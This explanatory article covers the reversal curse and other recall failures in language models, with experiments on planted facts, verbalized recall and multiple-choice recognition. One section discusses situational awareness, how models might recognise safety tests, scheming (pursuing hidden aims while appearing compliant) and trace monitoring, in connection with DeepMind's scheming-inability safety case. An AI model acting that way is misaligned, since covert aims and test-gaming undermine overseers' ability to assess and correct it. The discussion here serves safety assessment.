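# The reversal curse and other recall failures that written-out reasoning cannot repair

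## How a language model stores facts and what reasoning adds

The reversal curse is a failure of recall in large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini. A model trained on a sentence of the form "A is B" often cannot answer a question that gives B and asks for A. Berglund, Tong and colleagues named the failure in *The Reversal Curse* (2023), where they trained models on invented facts in one order and got almost no correct answers when they asked for them in the other. It is the best-known of several failures in which a model has stored a fact but does not produce it, because the words in the question differ from those that led up to the fact in training. Most leading models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which repairs many of these failures but leaves others untouched because of how a model learns a sentence.

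### Predicting the next token

A language model processes text as tokens, which are chunks about the size of a short word or a piece of a longer one. Given a sequence of tokens, it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. To produce text, the software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and repeats.

Training uses the same operation. At each position in a training document, an algorithm compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually stands there. It then adjusts the weights, the billions of numbers that determine the model's output, so that this token becomes slightly more probable after those words. For a document of tokens x₁ to x_T, training lowers the quantity

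L = −Σₜ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁).

The token to the left of the bar is the prediction target, and the text to the right is the model's input. The model predicts each token using only the tokens before it.

Berglund and colleagues trained models on sentences about invented people, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'." When the training algorithm reaches the film's title, the name precedes it, so the update raises the probability of the title given the name. The model also had to predict the name, but nothing about the film preceded it. The algorithm therefore never raises the probability of "Daphne Barrington" given "A Journey Through Time". Berglund and colleagues call the update myopic because it depends on predicting the title from the name, not on any later need to predict the name from the title.

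Bayes' rule can be used to calculate P(A|B) from P(B|A), P(A) and P(B), but a model doesn't do this calculation over its stored facts when it emits a token. It uses its weights to compute probabilities for the next token from the text in front of it. A training update could in principle also strengthen the reverse link, and Berglund and colleagues do not rule out a model that learns to store facts symmetrically. Whether real models do so has to be tested. This is hard to test with famous facts because the web contains sentences in both orders, and a model may have learned each one separately.

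### Facts in the weights and facts in the text

Training stores the sentence about Barrington as a set of small changes to the model's weights, not as text. Knowledge stored this way is usually called parametric knowledge. A fact is in context, by contrast, when it appears in the text the model is currently processing, including text the model has just written.

Models handle facts in the prompt very differently from facts in their weights. If the prompt contains the Barrington sentence, even small and old models almost always answer correctly when asked who directed "A Journey Through Time". The model can match the film's title in the question to the title in the sentence and copy the name a few words away. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen, 2026) describes the general pattern that models draw unstated conclusions reliably from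 facts in context but unreliably from facts in their weights.

A language model can retrieve parametric knowledge only through a retrieval cue, the words that come before the answer. "What film did Daphne Barrington direct?" is a forward question because it follows the order of the training sentence, in which her name came before the title. "Who directed 'A Journey Through Time'?" is a reverse question. Its cue is the title, and the training sentence never taught the model to output a name after that title. The model will still answer, because it always produces a next token, but its probabilities will favour names that sound like a film director's, and Barrington's may be no likelier than a stranger's.

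A language model's store of facts is like a printed telephone directory, which lists every number in town but is nearly useless to someone who has a number and wants the name. A patient reader could still find the name by going through the whole directory, but a model can't search its weights this way. It can only generate text, which may not contain the fact.

### Verbalized recall

Each token a language model generates joins the context and becomes part of the cue for the next one. A reasoning trace is the text a model writes before its final answer. Verbalized recall is writing stored facts into the trace so that later steps can use them. This copies the facts from the weights into the context, where models are good at using them.

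Suppose an unrelated training document also said that "A Journey Through Time" was filmed in Lisbon, and someone asks in which city Daphne Barrington has worked. No document states the answer. Her name in the question cues the fact that she directed "A Journey Through Time", and a reasoning model can write that down. The title, now in the trace, cues Lisbon. Once the model has written that too, it can answer from those two lines alone. Inversion works in the same way, because once the trace contains the full sentence about Barrington and her film, the model can read it in either direction.

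Reasoning also helps with questions that require no deduction. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) attribute this to two mechanisms. The first, which they call factual priming, is that writing down related facts makes the wanted fact easier to produce. A model that fails when asked outright for the tenth king of Nepal may succeed after listing the earlier kings. The second is extra computation. Every token the model writes gives the network another pass over the text before it answers, and even meaningless filler helps somewhat. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) give an example in which thinking of Australia's large cities, and then of purpose-built capitals, may help a model recall that the country's capital is Canberra. They add that the right reasoning for recall is whatever elicits the memory, so it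 need not resemble an argument or make sense to a human reader.

The drawback is that a false statement in the trace acts as a cue just as a true one does. Gekhman and colleagues find that traces with invented intermediate facts end in wrong answers more often.

### What the model must produce first

A model writes its reasoning trace by the same next-token prediction that produces its answer, which limits what the trace can repair. To answer the reverse question of who directed "A Journey Through Time" by reading the stored sentence backwards, the model must first write that sentence down, starting with "Daphne Barrington". Training only made the title more probable after the name, not the name more probable after the title. Since the name is the answer, the trace would have to contain the answer before it could help the model find it.

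Writing more reasoning does not by itself solve this problem. A thousand more tokens about time travel, film-making and virtual reality add to the cue, but they help only if they make the model more likely to produce the name, which they sometimes do. If one training document says that "A Journey Through Time" opened a certain festival, and another says that the festival's jury honoured Daphne Barrington that year, the model can recall the festival from the film and the name from the festival. It can then confirm the name by recalling the original fact in the forward direction. A strict reversal is a reverse question for which no such chain of other learned facts exists.

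Even then the model can guess and check, which is known as generate-and-verify. It writes down a director's name, recalls what that director made, compares the result with the question and moves on if the two do not match. Each check runs in the forward direction, so no step requires inversion. Chaudhry and colleagues note that the model must have some chance of proposing the right name. If the right name comes up with probability p at each guess, and the guesses are independent, it appears at least once in n guesses with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A hundred guesses succeed about 63 per cent of the time if p is one in a hundred, but about 0.01 per cent of the time if p is one in a million. The strategy therefore works quite well for questions about American presidents, of whom there are a few dozen, and is close to hopeless for an obscure person among millions. The checks can also go wrong,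 which lowers the odds further.

### Four ways a question can turn out

A wrong answer alone does not reveal whether the model lacks the fact or merely failed to reach it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, propose a way to tell the two apart from behaviour, without looking inside the model. They call a fact encoded if the model can reproduce it when given text like that in which it presumably learned the fact: for instance a Wikipedia article, cut off just before the words in question. They switch reasoning off for this test, so that the model cannot pass by working the answer out. Then they ask ordinary questions about the fact, with and without reasoning. For the film and its director, four outcomes matter:

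- The model never encoded the fact. Even "Daphne Barrington is the director of" does not bring up the title, and reasoning has nothing to recall.
- The model encoded the fact and recalls it at once, with no trace.
- The model encoded the fact and recalls it only with reasoning, because some line in the trace supplies a cue that the question lacked.
- The model encoded the fact and does not recall it even with reasoning. The right opening words would bring it out, and the trace never arrives at them.

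The last two outcomes begin as recall failures, in which a model has encoded a fact but cannot produce it when asked about it. Reasoning repairs only one of them. In the strongest models that Calderon and colleagues tested, nearly all the facts were encoded, so most of the remaining errors were recall failures.

How a fact is classified depends on the scoring method. Calderon and colleagues sample eight answers to each question and grade it by g = c / (c + i), where c is the number of correct answers and i the number of incorrect ones. A fact counts as encoded if g exceeds 0.5 on at least one of two encoding tasks, and as known only if g exceeds 0.5 on all four of its questions, two forward and two reverse. A model that always names Barrington's film but never names the film's director therefore does not count as knowing the fact, although it answers half the questions perfectly. Sorting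 each question separately is more informative for studying the reversal curse, since a model can recall a fact instantly in one direction and be unable to recall it in the other.

A model that gives the right name in two samples out of eight fails the majority threshold, even though anyone who samples repeatedly will see the name. Gekhman and colleagues therefore use a more lenient measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. In a fifth outcome, a model fails the encoding test but then answers correctly with reasoning. It may have inferred the answer from other facts or guessed correctly, or the encoding test may have missed a fact the model had stored.

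Producing an answer is harder than recognition, which means picking the right answer from several options. A multiple-choice question about the film includes the name "Daphne Barrington", a cue that the open question lacks, so a model can do well on the multiple-choice question and still fail the open one.

### Facts about the model itself

The account so far applies to facts about any subject, including those a model stores about itself. A situational fact is a fact about the model or its circumstances. Examples are that a particular company built the model, that prompts of a certain style come from a published safety test, and that some phrase in a prompt changes the model's behaviour, for example because training rewarded different answers whenever the phrase appeared.

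The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines situational awareness as a model's ability to access and use information about itself or the setting in which it runs. *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) uses a stricter definition, under which a model must know in technical detail how developers build and test models like it, be able to recognise which stage of that process it is in, and understand that both apply to itself. The paper illustrates the last condition with Brad Pitt waking up with amnesia. He reads in a newspaper that Brad Pitt needs a daily medicine but doesn't look for it, because he doesn't know that he is Brad Pitt. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which is sceptical of many claims about hidden aims in AI, similarly distinguishes third-party knowledge of how developers test models from first-party use of that knowledge.

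A model can fail to use a situational fact because it never retrieves the fact, or because it retrieves the fact but does not apply it to itself. Retrieval depends on cues. Berglund and colleagues point out that a prompt naming the paper behind a safety test would make the paper easy to recall, but a real test does not provide that cue. A paper typically introduces a test by name and then describes its items. The model under test is given an item and has to recall the name or description, which is much like answering a reverse question. Even when a model recognises a test, the result is hard to interpret. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates the evidence on situational awareness as conflicted, partly because a model that recognises a public benchmark may only be matching memorised text.

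People who assess whether a model could scheme, that is, pursue hidden aims while appearing compliant, have a practical reason to find out which of these facts it can recall, since a model cannot plan around a test it has no means of recalling. Largely for this reason, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Scheming AIs* (2023), considers models without situational awareness less worrying. Google DeepMind used the idea in a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a structured argument that the model could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims of its own. The company argued that such harm would require both great stealth and situational awareness, and that the model lacked enough of at least one. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines the sources behind the situational-awareness requirement and concludes that they support only the weaker claim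 that situational awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety. If it comes in degrees, an assessor needs to know which facts a model can retrieve and from what cues. A model that fails a direct question about how its developer monitors it might still produce the answer during a real task, when a file name or an error message supplies the missing words. If a model has to write a situational fact in its trace before it can use it, anyone monitoring the trace has a chance to read it there.

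## Experiments that teach new facts in one order and test the other

A model may have seen a famous fact in both orders, so experimenters test reversal with planted facts, which they invent and teach to the model in wording they choose. No other document contains these facts, so the model cannot have learned them in the other order.

The drawback of planted facts is that they appear in few contexts. A real film director appears in reviews, interviews and cast lists, each of which links her name to something else, while an invented one may appear only in a single sentence and its paraphrases. Most of the experiments also date from 2023 and 2024 and used models several generations behind today's, so their scores are out of date. The experiments are still the cleanest evidence of what models learn from a sentence through next-token training, because the experimenters know exactly what text they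 trained the models on.

### Thirty celebrities in each order

Berglund and colleagues used GPT-4 to write names and short descriptions for 90 fictional people, and split them into three groups of 30. For one group, the training sentences always put the name first, as in the sentence about Daphne Barrington and her film. For another, the description always came first ("The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne"). The third group appeared in both orders, though never in the same document, so that the model could learn that such sentences can be reversed. Each fact had 30 paraphrases in each order used, making 3,600 short documents in total. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, on all of them. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small amount of new text.

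The test used ten new wordings for each fact and accepted only exact matches. The largest version of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, scored as follows:

| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50.0 per cent is partly an effect of the scoring, because a long description is harder to reproduce word for word than a name. The zeros on reverse questions about the name-first group are worse than chance, since guessing a random name from that group would be right one time in 30. The model probably answered with names from the other groups, which it had learned to output after a description.

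Training can make a model slightly more likely to output a name even if the model still fails to output it, so Berglund and colleagues measured whether training had raised the correct name's probability at all. For each fact taught with the name first, they prompted the model with ten wordings of the description and averaged the log-probability of the correct name. They did the same for a randomly chosen wrong name. Across three training runs for each of four sizes of GPT-3, they found no significant difference in any of the 12 runs with either of two statistical tests.

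In one run of the largest model, the correct names had an average log-probability of −10.47 and the random names −10.28. If these are natural logarithms for whole names, they correspond to probabilities of about 1 in 35,000 and 1 in 29,000. The correct names averaged lower than the random ones in 11 of the 12 runs, but the runs are not independent because they all used the same 30 facts.

This result is a bigger problem for a model that can reason than the zeros in the table, because generate-and-verify would almost never have the right name to check. At one chance in 35,000, a hundred independent guesses would include the right name about 0.3 per cent of the time, and the description would not make it any more likely than the wrong names.

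One weakness of this comparison is that the random names came from the fine-tuning set. If some of them belonged to the groups in which names followed descriptions, a general tendency to produce those names could have hidden a slight increase in the probability of the right one. A smaller experiment in the same paper avoids this problem by holding the name fixed and varying the description. Berglund and colleagues taught Llama-7b, a 2023 model from Meta, 30 versions of the Barrington sentence. The model then predicted her name equally well after the right description and after descriptions of other people. But they used prompt tuning, which trains a set of input values and leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the result is weaker evidence about how weights store a fact.

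They tried several other ways to make the effect disappear:

- The paraphrases were meant to help, because earlier work had found that varied wording makes models better at using a fact. They did not help with reverse questions.
- The group with both orders gave the model 30 examples of facts that do turn round. It did not extend the pattern to the other 60.
- A larger set, with 100 facts per group, 100 paraphrases of each and 40,000 documents in all, left the smallest GPT-3 at 99.9 per cent on description-first facts in the trained order and 0.0 per cent in reverse.
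- Twenty combinations of training settings on the smallest GPT-3 and twelve on Llama-7b all gave reverse scores near zero, and the larger versions of GPT-3 did no better than the smallest.

People also find it harder to recall a sequence backwards than forwards, but Berglund and colleagues know of no human case as stark as this one, where learning a fact in one order has no measurable effect on recalling it in the other.

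### Instructions that name the response before the trigger

Another of their experiments replaced descriptions with instructions. The training data contained instructions for answering 1,100 questions, such as answering "What was your favorite book as a child?" with "Charlotte's Web". One version put the question first ("Answer X with Y"), and the other put the answer first ("Answer with Y when you see X"). For 1,000 of the questions, the data also included the plain question followed by its answer, which showed the model how to follow the instructions. They then tested the model on the other 100 questions, for which it had seen only the instructions.

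Llama-1 models with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters all scored above 80 per cent when the instruction in training had put the question before the answer. When the answer had come first, they all scored below 7 per cent, and in a longer training run the 7-billion model's score fluctuated between 0 and 7 per cent without settling. Berglund and colleagues attribute even these few correct answers to chance. The answers match their questions in theme, so a model that outputs some book title it has learned will occasionally give the right one.

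This is a harder test than the one with celebrities because the model was trained on 1,000 worked examples. Each paired an instruction in this order with the question and response it described, yet the model still did not apply the remaining 100 instructions. Some situational facts have the same form, such as a rule that a model should respond in a certain way when a certain phrase appears. On this evidence, a model that has read such a rule with the response first will not give that response when the phrase appears.

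### Models trained from nothing on invented biographies

Fine-tuning a finished model on a few dozen facts might store them differently from how the original training would, and the model might not have seen enough reverse questions to learn what kind of answer they require. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) addressed both problems in *Physics of Language Models* by training models from scratch on data about invented people.

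Their main dataset describes 100,000 people. A program drew each person's name from 400 first names, 400 middle names and 1,000 surnames, along with a birth date, a birth city, a university, a subject of study and an employer, all independently. The employer determined the sixth attribute, the city where the person works. Each biography has six sentences, one per attribute, each built from one of about 50 templates. Anya Briar Forger's, for example, first gives her birth date, 2 October 1996, and then says she spent her early years in Princeton, New Jersey. The name always comes at the start. In some versions each person has five biographies with different wording and shuffled sentences, and in some the full name opens every sentence.

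The reverse task, which Allen-Zhu and Li call inverse search, gives attributes and asks for a name. They wrote ten kinds of question. The kind that is hardest to answer uniquely gives only a birth date, which several people may share. The easiest gives all six attributes and asks only for the first name, so a random guess would be right one time in 400. Allen-Zhu and Li trained the models on all ten kinds of question, with answers, for half of the people (50,000) and tested them on the other half, whose biographies were also in the training data.

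The models scored close to zero on the people in the test, on the easiest question as well as the hardest, whether the practice questions came after the biographies or were mixed with them from the start. Allen-Zhu and Li repeated the experiment with three network designs, with models about five times larger, and with far larger populations in which each biography had an enormous number of variants. The scores barely changed. By contrast, models of the same kind trained on a well-varied version of the data answered forward questions about people outside the practice half with an average accuracy above 96 per cent.

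Allen-Zhu and Li also rewrote the biographies so that the name came after the first sentence, after the second or at the very end. Accuracy on the same questions rose, which rules out the possibility that six attributes are simply a poor cue for a name. The networks could learn to go from attributes to a name, provided that the training text put the attributes first. The practice questions taught them this mapping only for the 50,000 people those questions covered.

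The experiment supports a narrower claim than Allen-Zhu and Li's conclusion that language models "cannot perform inverse knowledge search, period." Because the program drew the attributes independently, only the biography itself connects Princeton or 2 October to Anya Forger, so the questions are strict reversals. Real facts rarely have so few links to one another. The models were also tiny, even by 2023 standards. Size may matter less here than elsewhere, since the networks had clearly stored the biographies, but no experiment of this kind has followed a frontier model from its first training step.

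Evidence from ordinary training text also addresses the worry about fine-tuning. Berglund and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Roger Grosse and colleagues that estimated how strongly individual training examples had influenced the outputs of models with up to 52 billion parameters. Examples that put A before B had far more influence on whether a model produced B after A than examples in the opposite order. The estimates rest on several approximations and come from private models, but they agree with the results of the experiments with planted facts.

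### What written reasoning did for the biographies

Allen-Zhu and Li also tested what happens when a model writes down a fact before using it. They fine-tuned models that could already recall everyone's birth month and subject of study to answer simple questions using these facts. One question was whether a person was born in an even month. Another used an arbitrary "luckiness" ranking of the 100 subjects and asked which of two people had studied the luckier one. In some training examples the model had to answer at once, and in others it first wrote the relevant facts, such as "Communications; Music".

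After practice on 50,000 people, models that wrote nothing down compared subjects correctly 53.9 per cent of the time, barely above chance. Models that wrote the two subjects first scored 99.6 per cent. When the question asked for the exact difference in rank, models scored 1.1 per cent without writing the subjects and 98.4 per cent with them written. Practice with written facts did not help models that then had to answer without writing them, so the benefit came from having the words in context.

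The remaining errors came mostly from the recall step. In the even-month task with 10,000 people in the training data, models wrote the correct month 91.0 per cent of the time. If they had answered correctly whenever they wrote the correct month and guessed at random otherwise, they would have scored 91.0 + 9.0 × 0.5 = 95.5 per cent, compared with their actual score of 94.2 per cent.

These are forward questions with a small calculation added, so verbalized recall works on them. Allen-Zhu and Li report no such written hints for inverse search on the synthetic data, and it is hard to see what a helpful one would contain. The employer determines the city of work, but none of the attributes leads to the name, and the stored biography begins with the name. The prediction that reasoning would fail on these reverse questions therefore comes from how the data were built, and the experiment did not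 test it.

Allen-Zhu and Li did find one case in which written-out reasoning helped a model recall earlier text from later text. In 2023 they asked GPT-4 for the Bible verse that precedes a given verse, and it often succeeded by writing down the given verse's number, subtracting one and reciting the verse with the new number. Web pages print verse numbers both before and after the verses, so both recall steps follow an order that appeared in the training data. They therefore class this as forward recall plus arithmetic.

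Novels have no verse numbers. Given a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice*, GPT-4 produced the next one 65.9 per cent of the time and the previous one 0.8 per cent of the time. The two tasks are not perfectly matched, and nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4 was trained on, but the contrast fits the idea that a reasoning trace can get round a one-way link only where another stored link provides an indirect route. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest adding line numbers to important documents for this reason.

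### The same facts in the prompt

As a control, Berglund and colleagues put the invented facts in the prompts of untuned GPT-3 models, together with three worked examples of the reversal. Three of the four model sizes scored 100 per cent in both directions. The smallest scored 100 per cent in one direction and 96.67 per cent in the other.

That control was easy, because the model had just read the one sentence it needed. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) made the comparison fairer. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model from 2024, the entire training set from the same celebrity data, either through fine-tuning or as one long prompt. With the full set in the prompt, the model had to find the right person among all the others, but it still answered the reverse questions almost perfectly.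 After fine-tuning on the same documents, its accuracy was close to zero.

They scored the models differently from the earlier study, comparing the probabilities of four names for each description, one right and three wrong, without showing the names in the prompt. Guessing would give 25 per cent, and the untuned model scored about that. The fine-tuned model fell to zero because it always assigned more probability to names it had been trained to output, whatever the description. This supports the explanation above for the zeros in the 2023 results. It also means that a score of zero in these studies does not show how much reverse knowledge a model has, because a strong tendency to produce certain names would push the score to zero whether the model had a faint reverse association or none. The likelihood comparisons are therefore stronger evidence than the accuracy scores.

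Lampinen and colleagues also tested bare comparisons between nonsense words, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", and found that having the facts in the prompt gave a smaller advantage. Their early tests suggested that nonsense names also hurt the model's performance on the celebrity data when the facts were in the prompt. So a model may fail to use a fact in its prompt, especially when the prompt is long and the words are unfamiliar.

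The other experiment tested strict reversal directly. Lampinen and colleagues took a real hierarchy of 110 categories of animals and objects, with their properties, and replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives with invented words. They spread the facts over 2,200 short articles. Fine-tuning alone produced correct reversals more often than chance, although the model did better with the articles in its prompt. The researchers suggest that the model reached some reversals indirectly, through other facts. For example, a model that has learned "birds include eagles" may get "eagles are a type of bird" right because it also learned that eagles have wings.

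They did not take the natural next step of removing the supporting facts to test this explanation. If it is right, the complete failures of 2023 happened partly because the facts were isolated, and a model should do better on reverse questions about subjects that its training data covers extensively and from different angles. An obscure fact from a single document would be much closer to Daphne Barrington's case.

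Lampinen and colleagues tested only one model and did not try any that reason before answering. They also found that fine-tuning worked about as well as the long prompt after they added model-written restatements and consequences of the training sentences, including reversals, to the training data. This result is also what we would expect if the link is one-way, because the model had now read the facts in both orders.

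### Picking the name from four options

A fine-tuned model that cannot produce Barrington's name from her film might still pick it from a list. In *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned six open chat models on the name-first and description-first celebrities from the 2023 study, leaving out the group with both orders. They then asked each question twice, once as an open question and once with four options in the prompt. The models came from the Llama 2, Llama 3, Vicuna and Mistral families and had between 7 and 13 billion parameters. The ranges below run from the lowest to the highest score among the six. Scores for open questions measure how many of the right words appear in the answer, so the few per cent on reverse questions may include partial matches.

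| Order in training | Given → wanted | Open question | Four options shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | Name → description (forward) | 91.5–97.4% | 65.3–74.7% |
| Name first | Description → name (reverse) | 0.3–3.9% | 64.8–78.3% |
| Description first | Description → name (forward) | 84.6–94.2% | 22.3–31.4% |
| Description first | Name → description (reverse) | 4.9–11.1% | 24.2–28.2% |

When models learned facts with the name first, they almost never produced the name in answer to an open reverse question, but they picked it from four options about 70 per cent of the time. When they learned facts with the description first, they did no better than chance on multiple choice, even on the forward question, which they answered well in open form. For example, a model could name the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" but fail to pick him from a list of four. The same pattern appeared in two models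 with 70 billion parameters and on a second dataset, about invented novels, in which titles replaced names.

The description-first results count against reading the 70 per cent as evidence that the model stored the fact in both directions but could not express one of them. If training stored a symmetrical link, the order of the sentence should not affect recognition, but it has a very large effect. The same results make it unlikely that the models simply chose the name that had appeared most often with the description, because names and descriptions appeared together equally often in both groups.

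A simpler account needs only one-way links. For a name-first fact, the answer options supply the candidate names, and the model only has to check each one in the forward direction. In a test on celebrity data, Lampinen and colleagues also had the model choose among four names, but they left the names out of the prompt, and accuracy was near zero. The two studies used different models and training, so the comparison is suggestive at best, but it fits the view that a name has to be visible to the model before it can act as a cue.

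One-way links do not explain why the models failed with description-first facts, because the question included the description, and the models had been able to name the composer from it when the question was open. Lin and colleagues propose that models tend to start from names whenever a prompt contains them. A model that has learned only to go from a description to a name then cannot recall the fact from the four names in the prompt, and it apparently does not use the description, which would have worked. A measure of which words most affected the answer gave some support to this, since names had more effect than descriptions in the middle and later layers of the network.

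Lin and colleagues also asked four of the models to write down the most relevant fact they knew before choosing. When the training facts put the name first and the question gave a description, the fact they wrote began with a name 82 to 97 per cent of the time. It still began with a name 71 to 89 per cent of the time when the training facts had always put the description first. The original chat models showed the same preference with real celebrities.

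This short reasoning step raised accuracy in some cases and lowered it in others. When the question gave a name and the options were descriptions, three of the four models rose from around 66 per cent to above 95 on name-first facts. When the question gave a description and the options were names, all four got worse, and one fell from 72.3 to 33.0 per cent. A plausible reason is that the models were prompted for only a single fact. When the question contains one name, the model starts from that name and recalls the true description. When the options are four names, it has to write one before it has recalled anything about any of them, and it may then attach the description from the question to that name. In one example that Lin and colleagues print, the model writes that Xavier Pendleton composed "Abyssal Melodies" and chooses him for that reason. Recalling what it knew about each of the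 four names in turn would have been a better strategy, but the prompt did not include that instruction.

For description-first facts with names as options, writing a fact down raised three of the models' accuracy from a little above chance to between 42 and 48 per cent, presumably because some of their traces did start from the description. Lin and colleagues stress that accuracy was still higher for name-first facts. But for two of the four models the gap had shrunk to about five percentage points, so a poor choice of cue explained part of what had looked like missing knowledge.

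More training did little to change that choice. Lin and colleagues extended training on the description-first facts from 3 passes over the data to 20, and multiple-choice scores stayed near chance. Adding solved multiple-choice questions about other invented people helped only with those people. These 2024 results cannot settle whether recent models, which have had far more practice at choosing what to recall before they answer, behave the same way.

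Multiple-choice tests can understate what a model has learned, as well as overstate what it can recall. A model that chooses the wrong answer may still produce the correct one immediately when asked without the options.

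## Experiments on wording, sequence and partial recall

A model can also fail on a question that runs in the same direction as its training text. Anya Forger's biography gives her name before her employer, yet a model trained on it may still answer incorrectly when given her name and asked for her employer. In these cases the question lacks other words that came before the fact in training, or it requires the model to skip or rearrange something it learned in sequence. A reasoning model can often produce the missing words from the question, which makes most of these failures easier to repair than the reversal curse.

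### One biography in one wording

In a companion paper on how models store facts, Allen-Zhu and Li used the invented biographies to test forward questions, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?" They again fine-tuned the models on questions about half the people and tested them on the other half.

In the simplest version of the data, each person had one biography, with the six sentences in a fixed order. The models memorised these texts almost perfectly. Given a biography up to an attribute, they predicted the attribute's first token more than 99 per cent of the time. After fine-tuning, however, they answered only 9.7 per cent of the test questions correctly on average.

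That average overstates how well the models recalled most attributes. They gave the right birth date 33 per cent of the time, which Allen-Zhu and Li attribute to its place directly after the name. Always answering "New York" gets the work city right 13.7 per cent of the time. If the models did no better than that on work cities, these two attributes account for about four-fifths of the average, and the models scored about 3 per cent on each of the other four.

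When each person had five biographies, worded differently and with the sentences shuffled, the average rose to 96.6 per cent with the same network and training settings. The average reached only 41 per cent with five rewordings in the original order, but 70 per cent with five shuffles of the same six sentences, so varying the order helped more than varying the words. A larger network, with 682 million parameters, still failed when trained on one biography per person, even after 1,350 passes over the data.

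### Where the models stored the employer

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li used probes. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict something from the numbers a network computes internally at each token. They froze the trained network, apart from a slight adjustment to its input layer, and fed it biographies. At several points in each biography, they trained a probe to predict the attributes that came later. If a probe can predict the employer as soon as the network has processed the name, the network has linked the employer to the name.

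In models trained on one biography per person, the probe predicted the employer correctly about 2 per cent of the time, close to guessing, until the word just before the employer, where its accuracy jumped to nearly 100 per cent. By then the network had processed the birth date, birth city, university and subject as well as the name. It had learned something like "a person with this birthday who went to this university works at Meta", which is useless when a question contains only a name. In models trained on five shuffled biographies per person, the probe could predict all six attributes almost perfectly before the first of them appeared.

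A second kind of probe used only the person's name as input. Its accuracy closely matched the models' accuracy on the test questions across all versions of the data. Whether fine-tuning could teach a model to answer therefore depended on how the earlier training had stored the fact.

This account implies that reciting the biography should repair the failure. The name would cue the birth date, the name and date together would cue the birth city, and so on until the model had reproduced all the words that preceded the employer in training. The main experiments did not test this, because the models had to answer immediately. Recitation could also fail, because an early mistake would become part of the cue for everything after it, whereas the 99 per cent figure comes from models that were given the correct preceding text at every step.

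This problem may be milder in real models than in the small ones. Allen-Zhu and Li added another 100,000 invented people to the training data, with five varied biographies each, and fine-tuned the model on questions about them. Accuracy on the people with only one biography rose from 4.4 to 86.8 per cent, although their own biographies had not changed. Adding general English text instead did not have this effect. Training on the varied biographies apparently led the network to attach attributes to names, even for people described in only one text. The web describes many people in many ways, which may help explain why rephrasing a question made no significant difference in the 13 deployed models that Calderon and colleagues tested.

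### Facts late in a document

Position also affects recall from ordinary documents. *Where is the answer?* (2024) reports how often fine-tuned models gave exactly the right answer, depending on where it appeared in the training document. The most successful training method was a form of next-token training with added regularisation (a constraint that discourages rote memorisation). With it, the models got 60.1 per cent of answers right when the answer was in the first position, and between 21.3 and 26.9 per cent when it was in one of the five later positions.

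The sharp drop after the first position fits the probing results. The first fact in a document follows little more than the subject's name, which a question can easily supply. Every later fact also follows other sentences, which the question leaves out. Doubling the amount of ordinary next-token training improved accuracy in the first position but helped little in later ones, and larger models still recalled facts near the end poorly.

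If the explanation is the same, the same remedy applies, and the model can reach the fact by reciting the document from its opening in the reasoning trace. The later the fact appears in the document, the more text the model has to recite correctly first.

### A year without its date

In their work on using stored facts, Allen-Zhu and Li found that a model may be able to give a full answer but not part of it. The biographies used the American date order, as in "October 2, 1996", so the month and day always came before the year. According to Allen-Zhu and Li's slides, the model was right about 100 per cent of the time when asked for the full birth date, but only about 20 per cent of the time when asked for the birth year alone. They had fine-tuned it on both kinds of question about other people, so unfamiliarity with the question does not explain the difference.

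Training had raised the probability of "1996" after Anya's name and "October 2" much more than its probability straight after her name and a question about the year. The full-date question is in effect the year question with the missing steps written out, so the near-perfect score on it is direct evidence that writing out those steps lets the model recall the year.

The order in which a model gives two facts can also affect whether it gets them right. In one version of the data, the employer always came before the city of work, which depends entirely on the employer. The model was right about 98 per cent of the time when asked for the employer and then the city, but about 5 per cent of the time when asked for the city first.

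The probes suggest that this happened because the network had partly stored the city as a fact about the employer. In models trained on this version, a probe predicted the first token of the employer 98.1 per cent of the time once the network had processed the person's name. It predicted the city's first token only 58.8 per cent of the time at that point, but 99.9 per cent once the employer's name had appeared. When Allen-Zhu and Li shuffled the sentences in the training data, models answered almost perfectly in either order.

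A reasoning model can repair both failures by writing out its facts in the order it learned them, then rearranging or trimming them for the answer. This requires writing more than the answer itself, so a prompt that allows only the year and no working would prevent it.

### Even months and later birthdays

Some questions ask for a function of a fact, such as whether someone was born in an even month. The earlier comparisons of subjects showed how much it helps when the model writes the attribute down first. The results for birth dates show that this benefit depends on how much practice the model has had and on which attribute it writes. The table gives the scores of models that Allen-Zhu and Li fine-tuned on answers about some people and tested on others.

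| Question | People used for practice | Guessing | Answer at once | Attribute written first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Born in an even month? | 10,000 | 50.0% | 75.9% | 94.2% |
| Born in an even month? | 50,000 | 50.0% | 95.3% | 99.5% |
| Born in a later month than another person? | 50,000 | 54.2% | 85.6% | 99.0% |
| Born on a later day of the month than another person? | 50,000 | 51.8% | 56.7% | 80.0% |

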